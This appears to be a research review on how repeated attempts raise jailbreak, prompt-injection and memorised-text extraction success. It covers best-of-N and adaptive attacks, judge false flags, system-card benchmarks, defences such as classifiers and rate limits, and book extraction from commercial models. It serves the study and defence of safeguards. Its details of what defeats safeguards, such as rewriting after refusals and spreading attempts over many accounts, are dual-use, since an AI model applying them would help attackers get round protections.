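An attack that does better than another on one attempt can do worse over many. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random text alterations and with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that attackers append to a harmful request. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on a single attempt, but random alterations had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random alterations succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

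The fitted distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM's average p is about 27%, but its α is only 0.16, so it works very well on some requests and hardly ever on many others. Random alterations have a lower average p, about 15%, but their α of 0.37 means that fewer requests have a p near zero. Testing a defence only against single attempts could therefore lead developers to focus on the attack that is less effective over many attempts.

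### The dispute over the curve

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the power law can give way to something faster. They added adversarial text to harmful requests, using two automated methods. One (GCG) searches for a string of tokens that makes compliance more likely, and the other (AutoDAN) evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. They then drew repeated answers from Llama and OLMo models. Without the added text, the unbroken share followed a power law. With it, the better description was

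unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants fitted to the data. When μ is zero, this is an ordinary power law. When μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually takes over and the remaining requests fall quickly.

Their explanation again concerns requests with p near zero. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, the power law can continue indefinitely. But if the adversarial text raises even the most resistant request to p = 0.01, each request has at most about a 0.004% chance of remaining unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues found that whether the power law holds depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from the power law, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it.

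Biroli disagrees with both descriptions. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's average p follows a bell curve, so fewer requests have an average p very close to zero than any power law would require. The exponent therefore keeps rising slowly with N and never settles. If so, a forecaster who assumes a constant exponent will predict too many unbroken requests. That would fit a remark by Feng and colleagues that SABER underestimates more often than it overestimates.

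Biroli tested the forecasts over a longer range than Feng and colleagues did, using at most 100 alterations to predict results at 10,000. On two Qwen models, the new model's forecasts of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, both forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The choice of curve therefore matters mainly for long extrapolations.

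Biroli argues that the exponential crossover can come from the size of the test set. Any finite test set has a hardest request. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends on that request alone, and for a single request it always decays exponentially. To check this, Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential phase began later for larger subsets, as expected if the crossover came from the test set and not from the model.

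This is good evidence about Biroli's own experiments but weaker evidence against Halder and colleagues, because Biroli says the model does not cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step. Biroli names GCG and AutoDAN as examples, and these are the two methods Halder and colleagues used. A direct test would repeat their attacks on much larger sets of requests. If the crossover moved to larger N as the set grew, Biroli's explanation would hold for those attacks too. If the crossover stayed in place, the adversarial text really would have removed the most resistant requests.

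### The worst of many different queries

SABER follows a fixed set of requests as the number of attempts grows. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead study a deployed model that receives many different queries. They ask how dangerous the worst of 90,000 queries will be if a developer has tested 900 and found no serious problem.

They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and look at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a reasonable estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) lies far outside the data. To reach it, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first convert each p into a score that rises with p:

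score = −log(−log p)

Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues argue that the scores should have the Gumbel shape, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a p above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size, and the line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast for one query in 10,000 is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 it is 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%. A test in which the worst query produces a harmful output once in 10,000 tries can therefore point to a serious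 risk at a larger scale.

From these forecasts the researchers calculate three kinds of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of the n queries gets a single answer. It equals 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) values, so it can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

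For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote large numbers of queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The researchers then tested two Claude models and their base versions. They usually defined p as the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without sampling any answers. Forecasts of the highest p among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

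Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake in safety testing, and the method did so in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases and had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

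Testing for one exact sentence is narrow, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries, drawing at least 100 answers to each and checking them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. About 75% of the time, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

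The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source and differ only in number. It also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, but real attackers do. A new group of users may also ask things that no tester thought of. The fit depends on ten queries, so one unusual query can shift the forecast. The largest deployments in the experiments had about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while popular chatbots handle billions of queries.

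*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows how the first assumption can fail: if the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment, the forecast can be far too low. The researchers applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. The researchers propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. In two small artificial settings, one a simplified case of jailbreaking, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

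Another approach is to measure small probabilities directly. Drawing 500 answers to a query with p = 0.0001 would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from it. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. This method avoids guessing the shape of the tail for the queries tested, but it requires access to the model's internals and doesn't predict what other queries users will send.

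### How a judge's mistakes multiply

Most of these estimates depend on a judge, whose false flags add up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers will, within 1,000 attempts, flag 63% of the requests that the model never answers harmfully. If 40 out of 100 requests truly succeed within 1,000 attempts, this judge will also flag about 38 of the other 60, so the reported success rate will be 78% instead of 40%.

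False flags also distort the shape of the curve. With the same judge, every request appears to have a p of at least about 0.001, so requests with p near zero disappear from the data and the curve bends towards an exponential. Biroli's results are consistent with this. On one Qwen model, the exponential phase began after about 100 attempts with a lenient judge, but after more than 10,000 with a stricter one. False flags could also explain the crossover that Halder and colleagues report, if adversarial text leads to strange answers that a judge misreads more often, though their runs without the added text used the same judge and showed no crossover.

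In Biroli's study, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3% of the same answers. The human checker agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The checker also found that 3% of the answers both judges had passed were harmful. Because the judges passed nearly all answers, the harmful ones they missed could outnumber those they flagged. A judge that flags fewer answers therefore reduces false alarms but may still miss real failures.

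*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The labellers' standard was fairly lenient towards the attacks, because they counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the information to be correct.

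The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and the judges did little better than chance. They may be more accurate across all answers, because the test included only answers that the first judge had flagged and so left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. But the doubtful answers matter most under repeated sampling, since a single flag is enough to count as success.

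Best-of-N attacks are especially prone to false flags because they give the judge so many answers to misread. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. This correction suits tests that stop at the first flag, as many do. Hughes and colleagues read the flagged answers themselves, so false flags are less likely to distort their results.

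A better test collects several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If a quarter of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flag gives a 25% chance that the request truly succeeded, and five flags give a 76% chance. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a judge may misread the same kind of answer each time. Adding more judges may not solve this, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were wrong.

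*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks, accepting some missed successes to avoid false alarms. This is usually sensible when each request is tried many times. If a judge misses half of the harmful answers, an attacker needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same reported rate, but even rare false alarms can eventually cause every request to be counted as broken.

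### Comparing one attempt with hundreds

Success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and published comparisons often mix one attempt with many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study by Huang and colleagues that preceded best-of-N jailbreaking. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, but its method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

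They then repeated part of the experiment to see how much the sampling settings had contributed. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, rising only at the highest temperatures, while the success rate within 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperature lowered p for many requests but raised it from practically zero to a small positive value for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average single-answer success rate, but they made a large difference after 49 attempts, because requests with p near zero hold that success rate down.

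Plain resampling can therefore compare better with jailbreak methods than its single-attempt results suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B at temperature 2, and 83% of the requests succeeded. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

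The 83% figure looks inconsistent with the results of Hughes and colleagues, who found that 500 plain attempts succeeded on only a small minority of requests. But they tested stronger models and used temperature 1. Many of the 160 requests behind the 83% were also mild. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps, and of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's rules. The 83% supports including resampling as a baseline in jailbreak studies, but it overstates how easily resampling extracts dangerous information.

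*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public collection, by giving each one to Llama 2 7B 100 times with the same wording. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted every request as a success. A stricter judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted half. With a single attempt per request, neither judge had counted any successes. Some of the 100 answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which helps explain why the first judge counted too many successes.

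The same study found that changing the number of answers allowed per request could reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks five answers, the story attack won by 50 points. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack was also cut from five separate searches to one.

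Even with equal budgets, a judge can make one model look safer than another. For a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

reported rate = t × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

where t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes more false flags on one model and more misses on the other, the reported rates are 60% and 46%. They point to a real case of uneven errors in Claude 2.1, whose particular way of answering safely led two judges to flag it as harmful far more often than other models. They recommend that researchers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

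## Defending and testing models against many attempts

A developer can protect a model from repeated attempts by lowering p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, or N, the number of attempts an attacker gets. Developers publish some evidence on p in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. Anthropic's cards are especially useful because they give success rates for several values of N.

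Most of those figures concern prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read while working for someone else. An email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages, for example. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The arithmetic is the same for both, except that for prompt injection testers count scenarios instead of harmful requests. Each scenario has a task for the agent and a goal for the attacker.

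### Success rates from 1 to 200 attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with British and American government testers. Gray Swan took attacks from its public competitions and kept 1,804 that transferred well between models, covering 37 scenarios. Each attempt runs one ready-made attack without adapting it to the model's answers. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt has succeeded.

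| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not quite even because Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard classifiers on, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public interfaces, which may lack similar protection.

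According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% at ten and 99% at 100. The actual rate rises more slowly, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty, as harmful requests do. These figures come from a different set of attacks, so comparing them with the table would not show how much Claude has improved.

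Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The next table gives results for the stronger of two versions of Shade, with the models' reasoning switched on. Probes are detectors that inspect what an agent's tools return, such as a file or web page, and flag text that looks like a hidden instruction.

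| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The attacker's skill can matter far more than the number of attempts. Against Opus 5 without probes, the weaker version of Shade succeeded on 2.7% of attempts. The stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.9%. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the weaker version but less robust against the stronger one.

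Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

In Anthropic's most adaptive jailbreak test, an AI attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times to achieve one goal. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked a message, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. These calls are steps in one search, so they are not comparable with 400 independent draws.

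*Best-of-N jailbreaking* does not use refusals to adjust later attempts, which may be a serious handicap against recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful goals. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. The study did not find that further rewriting helped much, so a few attempts that respond to refusals could be more effective than thousands that ignore them.

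### The arithmetic of a target

Suppose a developer wants an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts at one request to have less than a 1% chance of success. Then

1 − (1 − p)^10,000 < 0.01

which requires p to be below about one in a million. For small targets, the highest acceptable p is roughly the target divided by the number of attempts. An attacker who would settle for an answer to any one of 100 equally hard requests, and makes 10,000 attempts at each, lowers it to one in 100 million.

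Confirming that a model meets such a target is hard. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate below one in a million takes about three million attempts at a single request, all of them failures. In Anthropic's browser test, all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards failed. Even if those attempts were independent, they would only put the average success rate below about 0.3%. The number of attempts needed is one reason to forecast rare outputs from smaller tests, even though forecasting introduces errors.

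Limiting attempts makes the target much easier to meet. If the provider suspends an account after 20 attempts, a p of one in 2,000 keeps that account's chance of success at about 1%.

### Lowering the chance that one attempt succeeds

Training can reduce p directly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses and train more robust models before wider release. OpenAI also says that its latest models score so close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer measure further progress.

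If training cuts p to a tenth for every request, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Whether that is enough protection depends on the initial value of p. After a cut from 50% to 5%, an attacker with 100 attempts would still succeed more than 99% of the time, even though a single-attempt test would show a large improvement.

A system prompt can also reduce failures. In Anthropic's test of harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 failed to give a harmless response 5.3% of the time with no system prompt and 0.5% of the time with the one used on Claude's website. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and some of the answers it counts as failures discouraged the harmful act.

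Developers also add classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that check a request, an answer or an agent's next action. If a model complies once in 100 attempts and a classifier independently misses one harmful answer in 20, the combined p is one in 2,000. A second independent classifier with the same miss rate would lower it to one in 40,000. Anthropic's "auto mode" for agents uses probes to check incoming text and another classifier to check the agent's actions.

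In the browser test, attackers had ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, using attacks originally developed against an older Claude model. Without probes, 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in ten of the scenarios. With auto mode, every attempt against it failed. For Fable 5, auto mode reduced the success rate from 6.0% to 0.09%, or one attempt in 1,100.

Human testers also had little success against Fable 5.1's safeguards for cybersecurity. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Both companies spread their attempts over different tasks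 and approaches, so these results do not measure what 6,500 tries at one request would achieve.

### False refusals and weaker substitutes

Stricter classifiers also block more legitimate work. Anthropic blocks searches for security flaws in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons. It expects Fable 5.1 to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. For Opus 5.5, it again accepted extra false positives while it worked on more accurate classifiers.

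Safeguards can also reduce users' privacy. To discover that someone sent the same request thousands of times, a provider has to keep records of what people ask instead of deleting them immediately.

When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In the stronger Shade test without probes, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

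A safeguard against hacking therefore seems to have made agents easier to hijack. The size of this effect is uncertain because the requests that triggered the classifier may have contained the strongest attacks. On the benchmark with 1,804 fixed attacks, the attack success rate was nearly the same for both models, 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

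### Why attempts may not be independent

A classifier's effect on repeated attempts depends on whether it makes the same mistakes each time. If a model complies with 2% of attempts and an input classifier lets through 5% of harmful requests, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average.

If the classifier makes a fresh, independent decision each time, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of success on any request. If it always makes the same decision about a given request, however the attacker words it, 95% of requests never succeed and the other 5% almost certainly do, so the success rate after 1,000 attempts is about 5%. A test with one attempt per request would give the same average result for both classifiers.

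Real classifiers usually fall between these extremes. A fixed classifier gives identical text the same verdict, but a change in wording can change that verdict. A classifier that checks answers receives new text with every draw, even if the request stays the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a safety check is itself sampled, each retry by an attacker also resamples the check's decision.

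Attempts can affect one another in other ways. An attacker who learns from refusals may raise p over time. A provider that becomes suspicious may lower p or suspend the account, which makes p zero for that account. The formula for independent attempts gives the wrong answer in all these cases.

### Why an average block rate can mislead

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent on 61 malicious prompts, running each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time and failed to refuse in 59 of 610 runs. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone how those failures were spread across the prompts. If they came from six prompts that the model almost always obeyed, an attacker with ten tries would succeed on 10% of the prompts. If they came from 59 prompts that it obeyed once each, the attacker would succeed on 97%.

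Probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by about 78% for both versions of the Shade attacker. The number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell from 31 to 18 with the weaker version, but only from 38 to 36 with the stronger one. For Opus 5, probes stopped about four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the stronger attacker still broke all 40 scenarios.

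The average can also make a defence look worse than it is for most users. With probes, 2.05% of the weaker Shade's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If that chance had been the same in every scenario, at least one of 200 attempts would have succeeded in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. That happened in only 18, because the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Developers should therefore publish both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, as Anthropic does for these tests.

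A classifier that catches every harmful example in a fixed test set may still fail against a persistent attacker, who will keep searching for requests that the set does not contain. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's cybersecurity coverage test, but Anthropic does not expect them to be perfectly robust.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A provider can reduce an attacker's chances by limiting N, without changing p. The figures for these defences are worked examples, not measurements.

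**Rate limits** slow an attack. At 100 attempts an hour, 1,000 attempts take ten hours and 10,000 take about four days. The limits don't by themselves lower a patient attacker's chance of eventual success, but they give the provider more time to notice the attack or fix the weakness.

**Account suspension** limits N. With p = 0.001, an attacker suspended after 20 attempts has a 2% chance of success. With 50 such accounts, he gets 1,000 attempts and his chance returns to 63%. This defence therefore depends on how expensive or difficult it is to open another account. Payment checks or proof of identity can make this harder, though they also burden honest users. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, to people and organisations it has vetted.

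AI agents may make it easier to manage many accounts. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run influence campaigns on simulated social media, where it could acquire accounts but faced bans and rate limits. Its median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The scores covered the whole campaign, not just how the model handled bans, and the test did not involve accounts with an AI provider. The results still suggest that account limits may not stop an automated attacker.

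**Detection of near-identical requests** can trigger a suspension without a fixed limit. Let d be the chance that the provider detects the attacker and suspends the account after any failed attempt. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p = 0.001 and d = 5%, this is about 2%, about the same as with a limit of 20 attempts. Keeping it below 1% requires d to be about 10%, so detection can miss most attempts but must be roughly 100 times as likely as success.

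Repeated requests are harder to detect when the attacker changes the wording, and ordinary people also repeat requests. If a detector wrongly suspended honest users on one in every 10,000 retries, someone who regenerated 1,000 answers in a year would have about a 10% chance of being suspended. A provider could reduce this harm by counting only repeated requests that a safety classifier has flagged, but it would then not count attempts that the classifier misses.

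If a provider **caches its first answer** to a request and returns it whenever the request is repeated, 1,000 identical requests produce only one draw from the model. As with greedy decoding, an attacker can avoid this by altering the request. A cache that also recognises close variants would stop more of these attempts, but it might answer a slightly different question from the one a user asked. Caching also removes the variety that many users want from a retry, and if the stored answer is harmful, everyone who sends that request receives it.

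None of these limits applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer can then rely only on how far training has lowered p, and the attacker may be able to undo even that by training the model further.

### A determined attacker or an unrealistic test?

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually do not know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and each additional attempt makes detection more likely. On this view, a result such as "36 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts" overstates the danger of a deployed product and is mainly useful as a stress test.

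The opposing view is that an attacker only needs to succeed once and can often prepare out of sight. He can buy the same product, practise on his own agent and send the target only the attack that worked best. He does not know the target's exact setup, but many customers of common products have similar setups.

How much the provider can do depends partly on who makes the attempts. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has to send every attempt through an account, where the provider can count them. A success rate after 10,000 attempts overstates the risk from such users if the provider reliably stops them after 20.

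Prompt injection is harder to limit this way. An attacker can send one malicious email to 1,000 people without having an account with the AI provider. Each person's agent reads it once, so no account shows repetition, and the provider would have to compare content across customers to notice the attack. The average success rate is the more useful figure for this kind of attack. At 0.07%, the attacker would expect to hijack fewer than one of the 1,000 agents, and at 12.8%, about 128. For an attacker who keeps targeting one company, the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeds is more relevant, because a single success may be enough.

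## Extracting memorised books and articles by repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can also extract text that a model memorised in training, such as chapters of a novel or paragraphs of a newspaper article. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies partly over such outputs. In The New York Times's case against OpenAI, the two sides disagree about what an output proves if getting it took thousands of attempts.

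### One completion or many

A model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. It picks up only general patterns from most passages, but it can learn some almost word for word, especially those that occur many times in the training data. Researchers call a passage memorised if some prompt leads the model to reproduce it nearly exactly.

The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Testers usually use greedy decoding, so each passage gets one attempt and a yes-or-no result. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how this test can miss memorised text. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B matched the first 36 of the 50 tokens. It rated the correct 37th token second most likely, so greedy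 decoding picked a different one and the rest of the passage went wrong. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens.

Hayes and colleagues instead count a passage as extractable if it would appear at least once in n draws with at least a chosen probability, c. If p is the chance that one draw reproduces the passage, this requires

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

which is the formula for repeated attempts, solved for the number of attempts. At p = 16.2%, four draws give a slightly better than even chance, and 14 give more than 90%.

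A researcher who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p without making these draws, by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given the text before it. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 passages, and the calculation agreed with the results of 1,000 draws for each passage.

They then tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Repeated sampling cannot extract every passage here because the researchers let the model choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step. If any token in a passage is outside the top 40 at its step, p is exactly zero and no number of draws will produce the passage.

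Greedy decoding can overstate how much someone would extract in only a few attempts. On Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 draws per passage for the number of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing to match the number extracted by greedy decoding. The choice of method can also change how models rank. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

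With enough draws, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To check, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in Pythia's training data. Within 500,000 draws, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation even after very many attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the emails outside the training data came from a collection built for spam research and may differ from Enron's in other ways.

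### Near-complete books from commercial models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied probabilistic extraction to books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some of them thoroughly and could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Commercial models are harder to test this way, because developers add filters and train the models to refuse such requests.

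*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Eleven of the thirteen books it used were still under copyright in the United States. Most of the thirteen were books that Llama had memorised heavily, so the results do not describe a typical book.

The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used best-of-N jailbreaking, retrying with random changes to the instruction up to 10,000 times.

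They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in order and in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds matching runs of words, joins runs separated by only a few differences, and discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. A summary or an imitation of the book's style scores zero. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

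| Model | Altered requests before the first success | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report the best run, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. For most other combinations of book and model, the share reproduced was 10% or less. No model got past the first step on *The Duchess War*. All four models also failed, as expected, on a novel published after their training data ended.

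GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of *Harry Potter*, then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. It had memorised more of the books than these runs showed. The researchers extracted more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later answered the identical request, so part of the gain may have come from resampling alone.

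Extraction depends on whether the model agrees to continue the text and whether it has memorised it. The altered requests mainly affected whether the model agreed. Once Claude had complied, 480 requests to continue were enough to extract almost the whole book. The 258 attempts therefore mainly measure how well Claude's refusals held up, not how much of the book it had memorised.

A single count of attempts is also a rough measure of the chance of success. If every attempt had the same chance, a first success on attempt 258 would be consistent (at the usual 95% level) with a chance anywhere from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 10,000. For GPT-4.1's 5,179 attempts, the range is about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 200,000. These ranges overlap, but GPT-4.1 almost always needed more attempts than Claude, often 10 to 1,000 times as many, so the difference between the two is probably real.

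### Tens of thousands of attempts

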